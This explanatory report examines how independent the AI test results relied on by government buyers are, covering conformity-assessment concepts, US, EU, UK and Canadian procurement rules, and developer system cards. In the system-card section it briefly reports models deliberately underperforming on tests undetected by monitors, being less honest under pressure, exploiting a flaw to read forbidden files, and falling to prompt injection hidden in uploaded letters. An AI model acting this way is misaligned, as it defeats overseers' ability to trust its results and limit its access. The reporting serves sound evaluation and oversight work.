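# Independence of third-party evaluations of AI systems relied on by government buyers

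## What makes a test of an AI system independent?

Third-party evaluation is testing of a product by a body that neither supplies nor buys it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that AI systems get less rigorous scrutiny of this kind than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Governments still buy AI systems, relying largely on test results they did not produce. Some of those results come from the company that made the system, some from a tester that company chose, and some from a government institute.

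The worry about company results is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, describes the standard practice in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), an account of a workshop. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report, treats independent evaluation as a check on false claims. It also records the objections to making such evaluation compulsory, which are that there are few agreed standards to test against and that the cost weighs most on smaller businesses. The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars. An agency that accepts all these objections to compulsory evaluation must still decide how far to believe the test results it has.

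### A benefits chatbot and the results behind it

Suppose a welfare agency wants a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim. It hires an integrator, a contractor that builds products on another company's model. The integrator picks a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance available) and adds the agency's rulebook, standing instructions, a search tool and filters for bad answers. A cloud reseller runs the model on its machines and charges for each use. The agency has a contract with the integrator and perhaps with nobody else.

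By the time the agency signs the contract, several organisations may have tested parts of the AI system, but none of them has all the results.

| Who | Results it may hold | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Its own tests, some of them published in a system card, the report that comes out with a new model | Tests that went badly; anything about benefits rules; anything about the reseller's copy |
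| Tester that the developer brought in | Tests of dangerous abilities or of safeguards, often on a version from before release | Findings that its contract keeps confidential; questions it had no time or access to pursue |
| Government institute | Its own tests of the same model | Details it shares only with the developer; the finished chatbot |
| Cloud reseller | Records of speed, outages and changes of settings | Whether those changes altered the answers |
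| Integrator | Tests of the finished chatbot on questions that the integrator wrote | Early failures; questions it did not think of |
| Agency | A pilot or an acceptance test | Nearly everything that happened before delivery |

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, warns that a host, such as a reseller, may serve a model in a degraded state. The host may store the model's numbers at lower precision, run buggy software, format conversations wrongly or limit how much text the model can take in at once. If the developer tested the model with room for five hundred pages but the reseller allows only a hundred, the chatbot may answer a question about housing support with the housing chapter cut off, and the system card would not show this.

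Faults can also be in the software that the integrator wrapped around the model, as Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said at the workshop that Stanford HAI described. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, explain that a standard covering only the cord of a coffee pot cannot show that the pot is electrically safe, because it leaves out the heating element. The developer's tests are similarly incomplete because they leave out the integrator's software. They still have value, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model as well. But they also want separate checks on the system in its actual setting.

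### First, second and third parties

The terms "first party", "second party" and "third party" come from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines them, classifies checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, that is whoever provides the product, and the standard's examples include its designers, owners, investors and promoters. In a second-party check, it is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. In a third-party check, it is someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

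In the chatbot case, the developer, the reseller and the integrator are all first parties, and the agency is the second. Under the standard, an external body that acts on the supplier's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work, like a consultant who carries out a company's internal audit. Whether an outside tester counts as a third party therefore depends largely on how much control the supplier has over it. A laboratory that takes the developer's money can fairly claim to be a third party if it chooses its own methods, but not if it runs the developer's test plan and submits the results for the developer's approval.

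By the same rule, a laboratory that works to the buying agency's instructions is doing second-party testing. That may suit the buyer, which mainly needs the tester to be independent of the seller.

Government institutes are hard to classify under this scheme. The standard counts regulators and central purchasing bodies as second parties because they represent users, but Brundage and colleagues list government entities among possible third-party auditors. For procurement, it is simpler and more useful to count a body as a third party to a purchase if it neither supplies nor buys the system. By that definition, CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models (earlier CAISI, and before that the US AI Safety Institute), is a third party to the welfare agency's purchase. Readers of its results can then weigh its tie to the same government separately.

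### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

Sellers use these words loosely, and an agency that mixes them up can pay for one thing and believe it has another. An evaluation measures something, such as how many benefits questions a chatbot answers correctly. A result of 870 out of 1,000 does not establish whether 87% is good enough. Carnahan and Phelps stress that test reports in general are evidence, which somebody must still use to decide whether a product meets its requirements.

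An audit is an outside check of a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. An auditor might check whether the integrator reviews wrong answers every week, as its bid promised. Part of an audit is verification, which Brundage and colleagues define as confirming whether a specific claim is true.

Certification is a body's written statement that a product or management system meets a standard. Under ISO/IEC definitions, only a third party can certify; a supplier's own statement is called a "declaration". Carnahan and Phelps say declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. A certificate for the integrator's management system may be genuine and still have no bearing on the 870 correct answers. Accreditation is formal recognition that the testing or certifying body is competent and impartial.

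All four exist to give assurance, the justified confidence that a check gives to someone who did not carry it out.

### Three kinds of independence, and the look of it

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. This differs from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. The definition of independence is sound but lacks detail, and software engineers developed a fuller one decades ago for systems such as spacecraft and weapons.

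The engineers' professional association, IEEE, divides independence into three parts in an annex to its verification standard, IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2005). It has since published a newer edition of the standard (IEEE, 2025).

Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in building the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools, or at least test any shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the product. Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation from both the developers and the programme's managers. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they report to both groups at the same time without needing the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the budget, so they cannot block an unwelcome investigation by withholding money.

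The mention of programme managers means that the team inside the welfare agency that has promised the minister a launch date is not managerially independent either.

IEEE grades five common arrangements on these three parts. "Classical" verification, in which a separate organisation does the checking, is rated rigorous on all three, and regulations generally require it where a failure could cause deaths or great social or financial loss. When the developer's own staff do the checking, independence is conditional at best on all three. The chatbot's arrangement is closest to "modified" verification, which falls between these two. In that arrangement, a prime integrator runs the whole project and also hires the checkers, which compromises managerial independence.

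IEEE thinks this arrangement preserves the checkers' financial independence, because they have their own budget. However, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter in a National Academies Press review of the Space Shuttle's software, notes that the checkers get direction and funding from the same part of the integrator as the developers do. This more cautious view seems safer for a buyer, since whoever sets a separate budget can usually cut it. Separation was also partial in the Shuttle programme, where the safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the programme, but got part of its funding from the Shuttle office whose software it was checking.

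IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide to the accounting profession's international ethics code, distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Independence of mind means freedom from influences that would compromise the auditor's judgment. Independence in appearance depends on what a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude from the facts. The guide names five threats to both: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A firm that helped to design the chatbot's filters and later tests them faces a self-review threat, even if its staff are honest. No safeguard is enough for some threats, so the code forbids auditors, for example, to hold a financial interest in a client.

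Public auditors use the same two ideas. *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of an auditor who should not audit a federal loan programme because they are enrolled in it. GAO has its staff attest to their independence every two weeks. This standard is harder to meet in AI testing, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it.

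A purchasing officer has to judge a tester's independence mostly by appearance. She can't inspect the tester's state of mind, but she can ask for the contract, the invoices and the list of shareholdings.

### Seven things a buyer takes for granted

Together, these ideas yield seven independence assumptions. A buyer who calls a test result independent relies on all of them, usually without saying so.

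1. The company under test neither picks the tester nor pays it.
2. The tester decides what to test and how.
3. The tester has enough access and enough time to find a failure.
4. The tester may publish bad news.
5. The system that the tester examined is the system that the supplier sells.
6. The developer has not seen the test material.
7. Two testers who agree do not share the same data, tools or blind spots.

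Assumptions 1, 2 and 4 restate financial and managerial independence for a market where the developer often writes the contract. A fee that stays the same whatever the result is not enough to satisfy Assumption 1 because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, a tester may still suspect that the next job, or continued access to the model, depends on a favorable report.

Access and time (assumption 3) are a different sort of condition, because a tester who can't see enough may find nothing even if nobody pressures them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that external evaluators of frontier models often get limited access and information and little time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. For instance, a tester who can only type questions into the finished chatbot may be unable to tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a filter caught it. If the integrator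 later loosens the filter, the earlier result is weak evidence of how the chatbot will respond.

Assumption 5 rarely comes up in the older engineering literature, where the checkers normally had direct access to the software. Checkers of a hosted model can only reach it through a connection to someone else's computer, and the system that runs the service can change while the service's name stays the same.

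The sixth can fail without any cheating. Many test questions are public, and a developer that trains a model on large amounts of web text may include them unintentionally. The model then scores higher than it would on new questions. The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions the developer has never seen. But testing a hosted model means sending the questions to the host. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest that auditors plant marker text among the questions so they can later check whether a model was trained on them.

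An example shows why the seventh matters. Suppose two testers each have a 20% chance of missing a particular fault in the chatbot. If their chances of missing it are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the same public question set, and whether they catch the fault depends only on whether that set covers it, both miss it 20% of the time, so the second test doesn't reduce the chance of missing it. This could happen in practice, because guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that most evaluators will start by surveying public benchmarks, and some popular testing software comes with many of them installed.

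### Independent testers can be wrong

The seven assumptions don't depend on a tester's skill, so all of them can hold for a bad tester and most can fail for a very good one. IBM's work on the Shuttle showed competence without independence. IBM wrote flight software and had it checked by an internal team that reported to a different part of the company from the developers. National Academies Press describes the checking by the Shuttle's development contractors as rigorous, and notes that internal teams have the advantage of already knowing the system. Internal teams also share the developer's culture and commercial pressures, and from the customer's perspective they lack true managerial and financial independence.

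Distance from a project can also delay corrections. The US Air Force told the same review that outside checkers had found errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that the further a team was from the daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could fix the problems.

Developers also sometimes want outsiders for their expertise. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum (the association of frontier AI companies), lists extra expertise as one purpose of third-party assessment, alongside confirming the developer's claims. A biologist who fills a gap in a developer's team may well improve the test, but if she works to the developer's instructions, it is still a first-party test.

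A fully independent test can still produce a worthless result. Suppose a university group takes no money from anyone in the chatbot's supply chain, writes its own questions and publishes whatever it finds. It downloads a publicly released model, runs it on the university's computers and reports that the model is very poor at benefits advice, when the group had in fact got the conversation format slightly wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers this kind of error a particular risk for evaluators who host models themselves. It recommends a trial run to check whether the scores roughly match those published by the developer or other evaluators, and an investigation if they don't. This is sensible advice, but if only the developer has published scores, an outside tester has to use them to decide whether to trust its own.

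## What must a vendor prove before a government buys its AI?

As of December 2026, a company can sell most kinds of AI system to a government in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom without providing any third-party test results. US rules make the buying agency responsible for most of the testing, while EU law leaves most of it to the supplier. Canada is stricter about automated decisions by its own departments, and requires a published peer review for them when the stakes are high enough.

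### US agencies have to test for themselves

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

The strictest duties in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must run tests that reflect the real-world results it expects and complete an impact assessment that includes an independent review. The reviewer works inside the agency but must not have helped develop the system, so this is a second-party check. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these duties for a particular use by giving written reasons.

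OMB accepts that an agency often can't see a vendor's code, model or data. It suggests that the agency either put questions to the system and observe the answers, or send its test data to the vendor and get results back. Testing the system directly gives much better evidence. If the vendor sees the questions, runs the model and reports the score, the test is still first-party, even though the agency supplied the questions. The agency would not know whether the vendor had tested the version it sells, or had run the test five times and sent the best result.

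In M-25-22, which deals with the contract, OMB wants vendors to disclose how they tested a system and agencies to have the time and access to run their own evaluation. Time and access are the third of the seven independence assumptions, but an agency also needs staff who know how to test a language model. Neither memorandum requires a test by anyone outside the agency and the vendor.

OMB lists decisions about who gets a benefit among the uses of AI that agencies should presume to be high-impact. These duties might not apply to the benefits chatbot if it only explains the rules and a caseworker makes each decision. But if the chatbot wrongly tells someone they don't qualify, that person may never apply.

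### GSA's clause on large language models

OMB's memoranda apply to agencies, so the government needs contract terms to bind companies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies order from, has written a standard clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It published a draft in March 2026, a heavily revised draft in June, and the version now in force at the end of September.

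That version took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

GSA was mainly worried about what suppliers might do with government data and about political bias. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm alert, traces the concern with bias to a July 2025 executive order against buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas". OMB followed the order that December with guidance on what AI contractors must document and disclose. These origins help explain why the clause covers data handling in detail but has little on how well a system must perform.

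#### The vendor's documents

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to supply "existing commercial documentation" when the government asked for it. This included system cards or an equivalent, known biases and limitations, performance figures, bias-testing methods, and whatever an agency needed for its M-25-21 impact assessment. In June GSA added that contractors did not have to hand over source code, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring note. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the final clause still entitles the government to documentation and testing methods on request.

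A duty to hand over existing documents gives a vendor no reason to run new tests. If the integrator never checked the chatbot's answers on housing support, the agency can ask for every document on the list and still not learn whether those answers are accurate.

#### The government's own tests

The right to run its own tests is more useful to a government buyer than the documents. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to run automated assessments at any time, with its own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". For the benefits chatbot, that would include the integrator's software and filters and the reseller's settings. The fifth independence assumption, that the tested system is the one on sale, would then hold on the day of the test.

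The March draft also partly protected the sixth assumption, that the developer has not seen the test material. GSA classed its benchmarks and test data as government data, which contractors could not use to train models. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal its methods only if it relied on a finding of bias to act against the contractor, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

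The final clause keeps the right to test but weakens the contractor's duty to help. In March the contractor had to provide tools for running the government's benchmarks. As Zava (2026) points out in the blog post *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, it must now only make "best efforts" to provide them. The right also covers automated assessments, which suit a list of a thousand questions better than a long, confused conversation with a worried claimant. Agencies do not have to use the right, and one that has written no benchmark gets very little from it.

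| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | In force since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | AI provided to the government or used in doing the work | A language model processes government data, with exemptions for common commercial products and incidental use | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Companies bound besides the contractor | Anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI; the contractor answers for them | Four types of supplier, each with its own clause | AI subcontractors that handle government data |
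| Accuracy and bias | "Commercial efforts" to ensure unbiased AI | Ensure unbiased AI | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Kept, and still unannounced | Kept, with "best efforts" help from the contractor |
| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

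#### What vendors objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, found that many were about who should answer for a model that one company makes and another supplies. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how those models behave, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of contractors, wrote that "contractors can only be responsible for matters within their control" and that its members could not, for example, guarantee that another company's model was neutral.

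Nvidia made the same complaint from the developer's side. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no dealings with the government and never see its data. It could not then carry out the duties in the June draft, so contractors could not use its model. The Professional Services Council, a trade association for government contractors, also called these duties unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC, 2026). Pullin and colleagues noted that some suppliers might not know they were supporting a federal contract.

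The vendors had a point, since an integrator can't order a frontier developer to change its model. But the agency has even less influence over the developer. If the integrator doesn't take responsibility for the model either, the agency has nobody to hold to account when the model gets worse.

GSA made large concessions to vendors in its final AI contract clause. It dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", capped liability and limited the flow-down terms, which contractors must pass on to their suppliers. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a firm now counts as a "subcontractor" only if it both supplies something for the contract and handles government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this in the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

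His principle makes sense for confidentiality, because a firm that never receives government data can't leak it. It works badly for test evidence, because the model's developer holds most of it. In the chatbot case, the reseller handles claimants' questions, so the integrator must pass the terms on to the reseller. But if the reseller runs the model on its own machines, the developer may never handle those questions. The developer would then fall outside the definition, even though it ran most of the tests and knows which ones went badly. A developer that hosts its own model for the agency would be covered.

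The contractor must also use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. Will reports that the June draft required "due diligence" and also covered the model's developers and operators. The new wording may be more demanding, but it covers fewer companies and requires only that the contractor try to vet them. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor shows that it has complied through the terms it passed on, its subcontractors' signed assurances and a record of its own checks. An integrator may well have done enough if it asks the reseller whether the reseller's settings alter the model's answers and files the reply, even if the reply is vague.

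#### Notice of changes

A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes outputs less accurate. As Zava observes, the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may have been using the altered system for some time. If the reseller switches to a lower-precision copy of the model and the integrator does not notice for two months, the seven days start only then.

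Agencies get more warning of planned replacements. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version, or 15 if it is minor. But when another company decides to retire the model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor.

Zava gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic scheduled for retirement on 30 November 2026, with 61 days' notice. An integrator that took all five business days to pass on the notice would have left its agency about 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the successor is available early and the agency has its test questions ready.

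#### No independent test

The final clause does not require a third-party test, and neither did the March draft. Contractors show compliance only with documents that they and their subcontractors produce themselves. An agency could still require an outside test in a particular order, but it would have to find the tester and would probably pay for the work, either directly or through a higher price.

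### In the EU, most suppliers assess themselves

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties on the supplier, whoever the customer is. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Those uses include biometrics, education, hiring, policing, migration and public authorities' assessments of whether people are eligible for benefits.

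For every use on that list except biometrics, the supplier carries out the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. The supplier checks its quality management system against the Act, examines its technical documentation, and confirms that the system's design and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. In ISO/IEC's terms, the mark on such a system rests on a declaration rather than a certification, though a welfare agency could easily take the mark on an eligibility system as proof that an outsider had tested it.

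The supplier of a biometric system, such as face recognition, can use internal control only if it has fully applied official standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. The notified body reviews the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it can run its own tests if the supplier's are not good enough. EU law requires notified bodies to be independent, but the supplier normally chooses the body and pays its fees, so the first independence assumption fails even on this stricter route. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

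When AI is part of a regulated product, the older law covering that product determines whether a notified body must take part. Most software that counts as a medical device needs one.

Agencies buying now can't rely on any of this. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties. The duties for the listed uses will start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028.

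A public buyer can use its contract to make many of the Act's duties apply early. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has drafted model contractual clauses, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The clauses commit the supplier to the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping and accuracy, and give the buyer a right to audit the supplier. They are voluntary, and a small municipality may struggle to get a large model developer to sign them. It has a better chance with an integrator that is competing for its business.

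### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK relies on guidance. The *Guidelines for AI procurement*, first published in 2020, advise public bodies to assess data and risks before they go to market, to avoid "black box" systems that nobody can explain, and to plan for testing over the system's whole life. A department can make test evidence a condition of the contract and specify who must produce it. If it doesn't specify who, the supplier can offer its own results. Central departments must also publish records of some of the algorithmic tools they use. These records help outsiders ask questions, but they usually appear after the purchase.

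Canada has the most direct requirement for review by someone outside the project. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a federal department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision about someone. The department scores the project on a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels. From the second level up, the department must consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. At the fourth level, where the effects may be irreversible, it must consult at least two experts.

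The experts may come from another public body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. The department chooses them and pays any cost, so the supplier has no financial leverage over them. But the department also wants its project to go ahead, which could lead it to choose lenient reviewers. Publication offers some protection against this. However, the duty is only to consult an expert, so the department could meet it even if the expert read the documents and never ran the system.

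Canadian departments must also secure the right to test proprietary components when an audit, investigation or court case requires it, and to let outside parties examine them. The directive, like OMB's strictest duties, applies only to systems linked to a decision, so a chatbot that only gives general information could fall outside it.

### When suppliers certify themselves

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, keeps a register of companies that sell AI tools that listen to consultations and draft the clinician's notes. Suppliers join the register by certifying that they meet NHS requirements, including those on clinical safety, data protection and medical-device registration. Hospitals and surgeries that buy from these suppliers remain responsible for their own checks.

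Some of these requirements also rely on the supplier's word. NHS England expects tools that summarise consultations to have at least Class I medical-device status, the lowest-risk class. In the UK, the manufacturer of an ordinary Class I device itself declares that the device meets the rules, then registers it with the regulator. A hospital that sees both a register entry and a device registration may believe that two bodies have examined the tool, but both are based on the supplier's own declarations.

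A register like this still has some use, because it saves each hospital from asking the same twenty questions, and a supplier that signs a false statement has something to lose. It works much better for facts a buyer can check in a minute, such as whether a security certificate exists, than for how often the tool leaves a drug allergy out of the notes.

The table compares the minimum under each set of rules. A buyer can usually ask for more.

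| Rules | Who tests or assesses | Who pays | Evidence accepted | What the buyer may test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, OMB memoranda | The agency, for high-impact uses | The agency | The agency's own tests, an internal review and the vendor's disclosures | The system before use, by querying it if nothing else is possible |
| US, GSA clause | The vendor; the government if it chooses | Each for its own work | Vendor documents, subcontractors' assurances and records of checks | The deployed system, by automated assessment |
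| EU, most listed high-risk uses (from December 2027) | The supplier | The supplier | A declaration of conformity and technical documentation | Whatever the contract allows; the model clauses add an audit right |
| EU, some biometric systems and regulated products (from December 2027 and August 2028) | Usually a notified body | The supplier | The notified body's certificate | Whatever the contract allows |
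| UK guidance | Whoever the contract names | Whoever the contract names | Whatever the buyer specifies | Whatever the contract allows |
| Canada, automated decisions from the second impact level | The department, plus at least one expert reviewer | The department | The department's tests and a published peer review | The system before launch; proprietary parts for audits and investigations |
| NHS England's note-taking register | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier's own certification | Whatever the hospital negotiates |

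## How far can a buyer rely on the developer's own safety evaluations?

Under most of these rules the supplier provides the test results, and for a frontier model many of them come from the developer's system card. A buyer can learn a lot from the card, especially about the model's weaknesses. Favourable results need more caution, because outsiders rarely know which results the developer left out. A card also contains almost nothing about a product that somebody else has built on the model.

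### What a system card covers

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. In it, OpenAI reports how Astra handled harmful requests, health questions and attempts to trick it, how often it made factual errors, and whether it stayed within its permissions when working alone. Most of the scores compare Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

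Several of these tests matter to the welfare agency. If claimants can upload letters to the chatbot, someone might hide instructions to the model in a letter, which security researchers call prompt injection. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 such attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models tasks that needed a search tool, but didn't give them a working one. Sol failed to report the problem ten times as often as Astra did. That is mildly reassuring for a chatbot that depends on search, although a tool that returns the wrong chapter is harder to notice than one that returns nothing.

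None of these scores is an error rate for the agency's chatbot. OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations in which ChatGPT users had already reported a factual error, and it warns that it expects the rates to be much higher than in ordinary use. It also didn't test the model on the agency's rulebook, which OpenAI has never seen.

The integrator's standing instructions could also change the results a great deal. In simulated office software, OpenAI measured how often its models did something the user had not intended, such as leaking data or making an unauthorised payment. Giving the models a policy on when to ask for approval reduced Sol's rate from 18.8% of tests to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The integrator will write different instructions, and their effect is unknown until somebody tests them.

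OpenAI also ran many of its safety tests without the filters and monitoring that surround the model in its own products, to see how the model itself behaves. The chatbot will have the integrator's filters, which may miss bad answers or block a harmless question about disability. The chatbot's users will be different too. Many of OpenAI's test conversations came from ChatGPT users and the company's own programmers, while a claimant may leave out important facts and ask about three benefits at once.

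### Reasons to trust the developer

Developers know more about their models than anyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. The company's staff studied the model's internal workings, reviewed its training and tested a version without safeguards. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and counted about half as many serious warnings as for Sol. To repeat this, an outside tester would have needed the records of those tasks and the computing power to run them.

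Both companies also publish results that make them look bad. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and that during an outside partner's tests it had exploited a flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach. A company has little reason to invent such findings, so a buyer can generally believe them. However, some warnings also serve as advertising. OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" under its own safety policy, and some customers will take that as a recommendation.

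Lying to a government customer is also risky. Under the US False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that makes a false claim for payment knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. In the chatbot case, though, the integrator asks for payment, not the developer. The Act also covers a company that causes someone else to make a false claim, but this would be harder to prove against a developer that had only published a card.

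Two state laws apply to developers directly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework describing how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they do if it is. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and to what extent outside evaluators took part. They can put this summary in the model's system card. A developer could presumably comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

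New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill with the final text, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, and the bill gives misled customers no right to sue. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which legislators cut from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. For a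 company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

The bigger limitation for most government buyers is that both laws concern catastrophic risk. They define this as the risk that a model will help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escape control, in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A developer could, for example, exaggerate how well its model explains housing support without breaking either law.

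### What developers leave out

Even an honest score is hard to check if the developer hasn't published the settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Evaluation Cards*. They used 52 papers and a round of interviews to work out what a test report should contain. They then compared this with 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, collected from leaderboards, testing software and direct contributions.

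The results covered 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. In 96.5% of these, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the limit on answer length or the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, results were available from both the developer and a third party. On average, the third parties had supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers 0.0%. Descriptions of the benchmarks were also incomplete, with 10.7% of the fields filled in for the median benchmark.

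Cross-checking was also rare. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs, though that party was often independent. Developers were the sole source for 0.8% of pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. There were 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same measure, and scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than 5%.

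These figures cover only the settings recorded in the database, which may have missed some that developers reported deep in a long PDF. A figure of exactly 0.0% makes such omissions more likely. For instance, OpenAI gives the level of reasoning effort for many of Astra's tests, although that is not one of the basic settings that Reuel and colleagues counted. But a purchasing officer who relies on the same public sources will find the same gaps.

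#### Choosing the best score

Missing settings may be due to carelessness, but choosing which results to publish is worse. The best evidence of this selective publication comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, and examined the site's practices between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Google had 10 such versions on the main leaderboard in early 2025. Meta had 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle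 images.

One version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on LMArena. The public got a different version, which gave shorter and plainer answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled the ranked version "experimental", but many users assumed the score belonged to the released model.

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models to see how much a developer can gain by choosing which score to report. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error overlapped, so chance alone can explain the gap. A developer that could discard the lower score would gain 17 points without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

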